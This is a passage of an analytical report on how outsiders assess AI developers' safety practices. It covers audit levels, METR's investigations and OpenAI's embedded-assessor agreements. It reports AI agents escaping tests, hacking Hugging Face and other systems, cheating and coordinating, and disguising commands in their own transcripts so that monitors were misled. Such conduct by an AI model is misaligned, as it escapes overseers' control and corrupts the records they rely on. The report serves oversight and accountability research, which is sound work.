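The opposite objection is that an assessor who may use her own judgement can justify almost anything. Under the NRC's rules, for example, it may close an issue because it has gained confidence in the company's efforts, even if the site still has enough findings for a theme. That confidence may be well founded, but outsiders can only check it if the NRC explains the reasons for it. The NRC must at least state its criteria for closing an issue in a letter to the company.

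Some regulators doubt that objective measurement of culture is worth pursuing. Ho Nieh, an NRC commissioner, voted in December 2025 to drop the 23 narrow causes. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025), he criticised the "inherent subjectivity" of the old system but cautioned against any order to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. He argued that the agency has few specialists in behavioural science and sees no need for the effort where nothing suggests a problem. He would rely partly on the inspectors who work at each plant.

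Nieh is probably right that a resident inspector will notice things that no count would reveal. But others can't use her impressions until she writes down what she saw, and waiting for signs of trouble is risky because complacent organisations tend to have good figures. Nieh's own vote is a better example of accountable judgement. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) includes each commissioner's vote sheet and comments, so anyone can read his reasons and dispute them. An assessment team could publish its disagreements in the same way.

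Assessors can therefore be held accountable for the reasons behind an open judgement, even if nobody can repeat it like a measurement. A few design choices determine how much of each kind of accountability a scheme offers.

| Design choice | Easier to check | More room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of levels | Counts and time limits | Descriptions of typical behaviour |
| Labels for findings | A few broad ones | Many specific ones |
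| Conflicting evidence | The worst result counts | The assessor weighs the sources and explains why |
| Departures from the rules | A senior official must approve them | The assessor may depart if she gives written reasons |
| Consequences of a rating | Automatic | A separate decision |

A scheme can make different choices for different criteria. Time limits and automatic consequences suit the halting of a dangerous run, where an assessor can measure the result and a mistake could be catastrophic. They work badly for mindfulness, because staff who were given a target for the number of concerns to raise would soon raise trivial ones. To rate mindfulness, an assessor should describe what she saw in several meetings and explain her rating.

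The rules for departing from the rating can also depend on whether the assessor wants stricter or looser limits. She could recommend stricter limits than the rating requires if she gives written reasons, but need a second signature to recommend looser ones. The developer would sometimes lose a few weeks of training to an overcautious assessor, but it could use the published reasons to appeal.

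## Who assesses AI developers, and with what access

The assessors in the constructed record could choose when to hold each drill, question on-call staff separately and publish a rating that managers disliked. People who assess real AI developers seldom have these freedoms because they work by agreement with the company, which can decide what they see, whom they talk to and often what they publish.

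Brundage and colleagues reviewed the state of outside assessment in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, who can send a model questions and read its answers. Companies took part voluntarily and often changed their models later without giving evaluators access to the new versions. Most assessments concerned models, and comparatively few covered safety culture or how companies manage risk.

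Even a good test of a model is a limited guide to what it will do in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says that results may mean little outside the settings researchers tested.

### Grading companies from their documents

Outsiders who have no agreement with a company can still grade what it publishes. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Its 65 criteria, based on risk management in older safety-critical industries, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

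Anyone can repeat this exercise, because the documents are public. But someone who scored the developer in the constructed record on its written policy alone would have missed its main problem. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because staff will find it hard to respect a limit that their company has never written down. Some companies may, however, have unpublished internal rules.

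The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index and sends them a questionnaire. In its answers for the July 2025 edition, OpenAI said the outside groups that tested its o3 model included the American and British government institutes for AI safety and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It said these groups had received early versions of the model as well as the final candidates. Such answers are useful for comparing companies' stated practices, but they are self-reported and don't show what managers did with the test results.

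### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, an organisation chart and a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
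| 2. Moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas she did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

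Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if people invested in the necessary tools soon.

The scale improves on the accountants' two levels of assurance because it shows how much the auditor has to trust the company. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her. Even a thorough level 2 audit should therefore not reassure a regulator who suspects a cover-up.

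Brundage and colleagues also explain how an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. She may examine the best-known product while the company uses a riskier model elsewhere. Suppose a developer uses 40 models internally and one is dangerous. An auditor who examines four at random has a 10% chance of including it, but if she examines four that the company suggests, she may have no chance. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one the company never meant to release. An auditor's findings may also soon be out of date, because engineers can give a model a new tool or relax a filter the day after she leaves.

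Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and another evaluator, Transluce, helped write the proposal, and these organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but governments should seek other opinions on how many audits they need. To guard against auditors' own interests, Brundage and colleagues want a public body to supervise auditors and, at level 3, someone other than the audited company to pay.

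### METR's assessment of four companies

METR came closer than most evaluators to assessing companies rather than products. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

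METR sent the companies a draft of its 2026 report a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they could not veto the final text. This was an improvement on a review months earlier, when METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's safety tests for a model with downloadable weights under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review.

The companies still had considerable power over the result. Any of them could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. A reader therefore can't tell whether the four companies that finished were the only ones that started, or whether others with worse monitoring dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential facts about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.

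METR discloses that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These may have been reasonable concessions in return for access in a first attempt, but they make the report much less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest controls. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

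### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After the July breach, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study what its agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, from 29 to 31 July. They raised questions they could not answer with the data they had, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. The researchers kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and took it for a stage in a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped to organise much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

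They also had far more material than three people could read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each a very long record of one agent's actions and reasoning. If all three had read for 12 hours a day for all six days, they would have had about ten minutes per transcript. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In an article in The Indian Express, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

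The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. All the examples the researchers found were small, but an investigator who relies on an agent's record of its own work needs a second record that the agent can't alter.

The limits on scope affected the verdict even more than the lack of time did. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, although the whole episode lasted about two months. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the breach of OpenAI's own systems. According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that breach was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether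 OpenAI was fixing the problem.

OpenAI's investigation and its plans for improvement were out of scope too. The researchers could describe how agents cheated and cooperated, but they had no mandate to judge how staff had responded. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. The dates showing how slowly the late-May warning was passed on come from OpenAI, and these investigators did not check them. Publishing such damaging dates counts in OpenAI's favour, but an assessor would still want to see the original messages.

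METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. That is within the estimated price of a whole level 1 audit. The researchers acknowledge that they also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an accident. They say this influenced how they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

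OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The company believes the collaboration sets an important precedent and promises to use what it learned to support future investigations better. The researchers praised OpenAI for answering their questions during a busy period and sharing more data than it had first offered. This is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated within the scope it had chosen, but it does not show how the company would treat an investigator who wanted to examine its managers' decisions.

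A full inquiry into causes would need more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. It would probably be best to have a quick report like this one, followed by a longer inquiry whose scope the company does not set.

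### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors who work inside a company in this way are called embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

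The four assignments are quite different. The blogger thezvi quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, whether models have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

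| Assessment | What assessors examine | Access | What the company supplies | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Risks from AI agents used inside each company | Internal models and confidential information | Model access, but no payment | METR writes the text, and companies may redact facts or withdraw |
| The Hugging Face investigation | What agents did, mostly from 7 to 13 July | About 1,300 transcripts, on OpenAI's premises | About $400,000 of free model use, but no payment | OpenAI may redact anything non-public |
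| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could work against OpenAI undetected | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Tools and computing power | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential facts, but not because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests | Selected models, test results and researchers | Tools and computing power | Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

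Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team.

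OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because an assessor could have excellent access to a model but almost none to the people who decide what to do with it.

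The rules on interviews would be a serious problem for anyone judging OpenAI as an organisation. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an engineer who wants to report that her manager ignored a warning may keep quiet. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

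If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The American nuclear regulator has a similar rule, but its assessors can look for support in a plant's records, whereas Apollo depends much more on the company it is assessing. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection, because readers can learn something from repeated refusals on one subject.

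### Who decides what gets published

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of those people said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

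Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators that have already worked with Anthropic control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

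Companies have a legitimate worry that an embedded assessor might learn how they train their best models and then go to work for a rival. A contract can't make the assessor forget that information. One proposed safeguard would bar assessors from working inside two companies at the same time. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in the Indian Express article that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. She is right that secrecy and inspection can coexist, although nuclear inspectors usually have legal authority.

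A right to redact confidential facts can give a company nearly as much control over a report as a right to approve it, depending on who defines "confidential". Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so a company that may remove anything non-public can remove almost any finding. OpenAI had that right over the Hugging Face report. The researchers' private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable, but readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals.

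Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is harder to defend. A new firm needs the company's goodwill most and is least able to resist a request to soften a finding. If the company must approve a new firm's first report, the public will not know whether a favourable report is the firm's honest opinion or only what the company would approve. A short list of protected subjects, such as training methods and security details, would address the worry about leaks better than requiring approval. An independent person could settle disputes about what belongs on the list, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for disputes over access.

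More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter demanding minimum conditions for evaluators, including control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. AI developers can still choose evaluators who accept weaker conditions. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on their talks, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

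### What laws and the White House accord require

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models and controls what they can do.
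2. An internal team checks that this monitoring and control work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This division of responsibility is sensible, and a board committee might have learned sooner about OpenAI's late-May warning. But each company chooses its own auditor, and there is no common test. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what their own audits measure. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives an assessor no way to insist on an interview.

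Laws go further, though most still require disclosure rather than inspection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. These deadlines test a small part of awareness, because a company cannot report an incident on time if its own staff have not passed it on. But a company that fails to recognise an incident will not report it, so its record will look clean.

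The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to placing a duty on the organisation itself. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to assign responsibility for the most serious risks, give the people responsible enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. An assessor would still have to decide what a healthy culture looks like, as with the nuclear industry's lists of traits. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws fully cover only information security.

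The European Commission also has powers that no private assessor has. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. According to Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

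Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have one every year from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a poor framework can pass. Many of the frameworks SaferAI scored had no clear point at which the company would stop developing a model, which leaves an auditor no clear limit to check the company against. Auditors should therefore judge the framework itself as well as whether the company follows it.

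### How much of this judges the company

Little of this work assesses the company itself, and the work that does focuses on control. METR has attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, to see what they miss. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it. These are good tests of detection, but control also depends on how people respond. On 27 June, OpenAI's alarm worked, but staff let the hacking test continue. The published plans for the four new assessments do not include measuring how long staff take to stop a run or finding out who believes they are allowed to order a stop.

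Standards for evaluators, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), also focus on testing models' capabilities and safeguards. A developer could follow such advice perfectly and still be slow to halt a dangerous run.

Transluce's assignment comes closest to testing understanding, because Transluce will look for what OpenAI's own tests leave out. An assessor of the flour mill would have needed to look for hazards missing from the mill's list in the same way. If Transluce finds important gaps, that will be evidence that OpenAI misunderstood some of its risks. But six weeks of work on tests will not show whether the staff who approve a training run can explain its dangers or predict the results. If those staff gave Transluce a few dated predictions before each test, they would add that evidence with very little extra work.

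Awareness gets the least attention, and to judge it an assessor has to trace how warnings move through the company. METR's proposal for assessing developers includes analysing their internal incidents and, according to thezvi, uses the Hugging Face breach as its example. OpenAI acknowledges that the first phase of its agreement with METR is narrower than that proposal. That phase covers one training run, and the assessors cannot read the internal messages where a warning like the one in late May would have appeared.

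Level 2 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would cover much of what is missing, because the auditor would interview people across the company and see records of decisions and past incidents. Nuclear regulators already work in much this way, so the method needs no new science. An AI developer could agree to it now by giving the assessor a staff list, the incident log and permission to ask anyone named in either document what they knew and whom they told.
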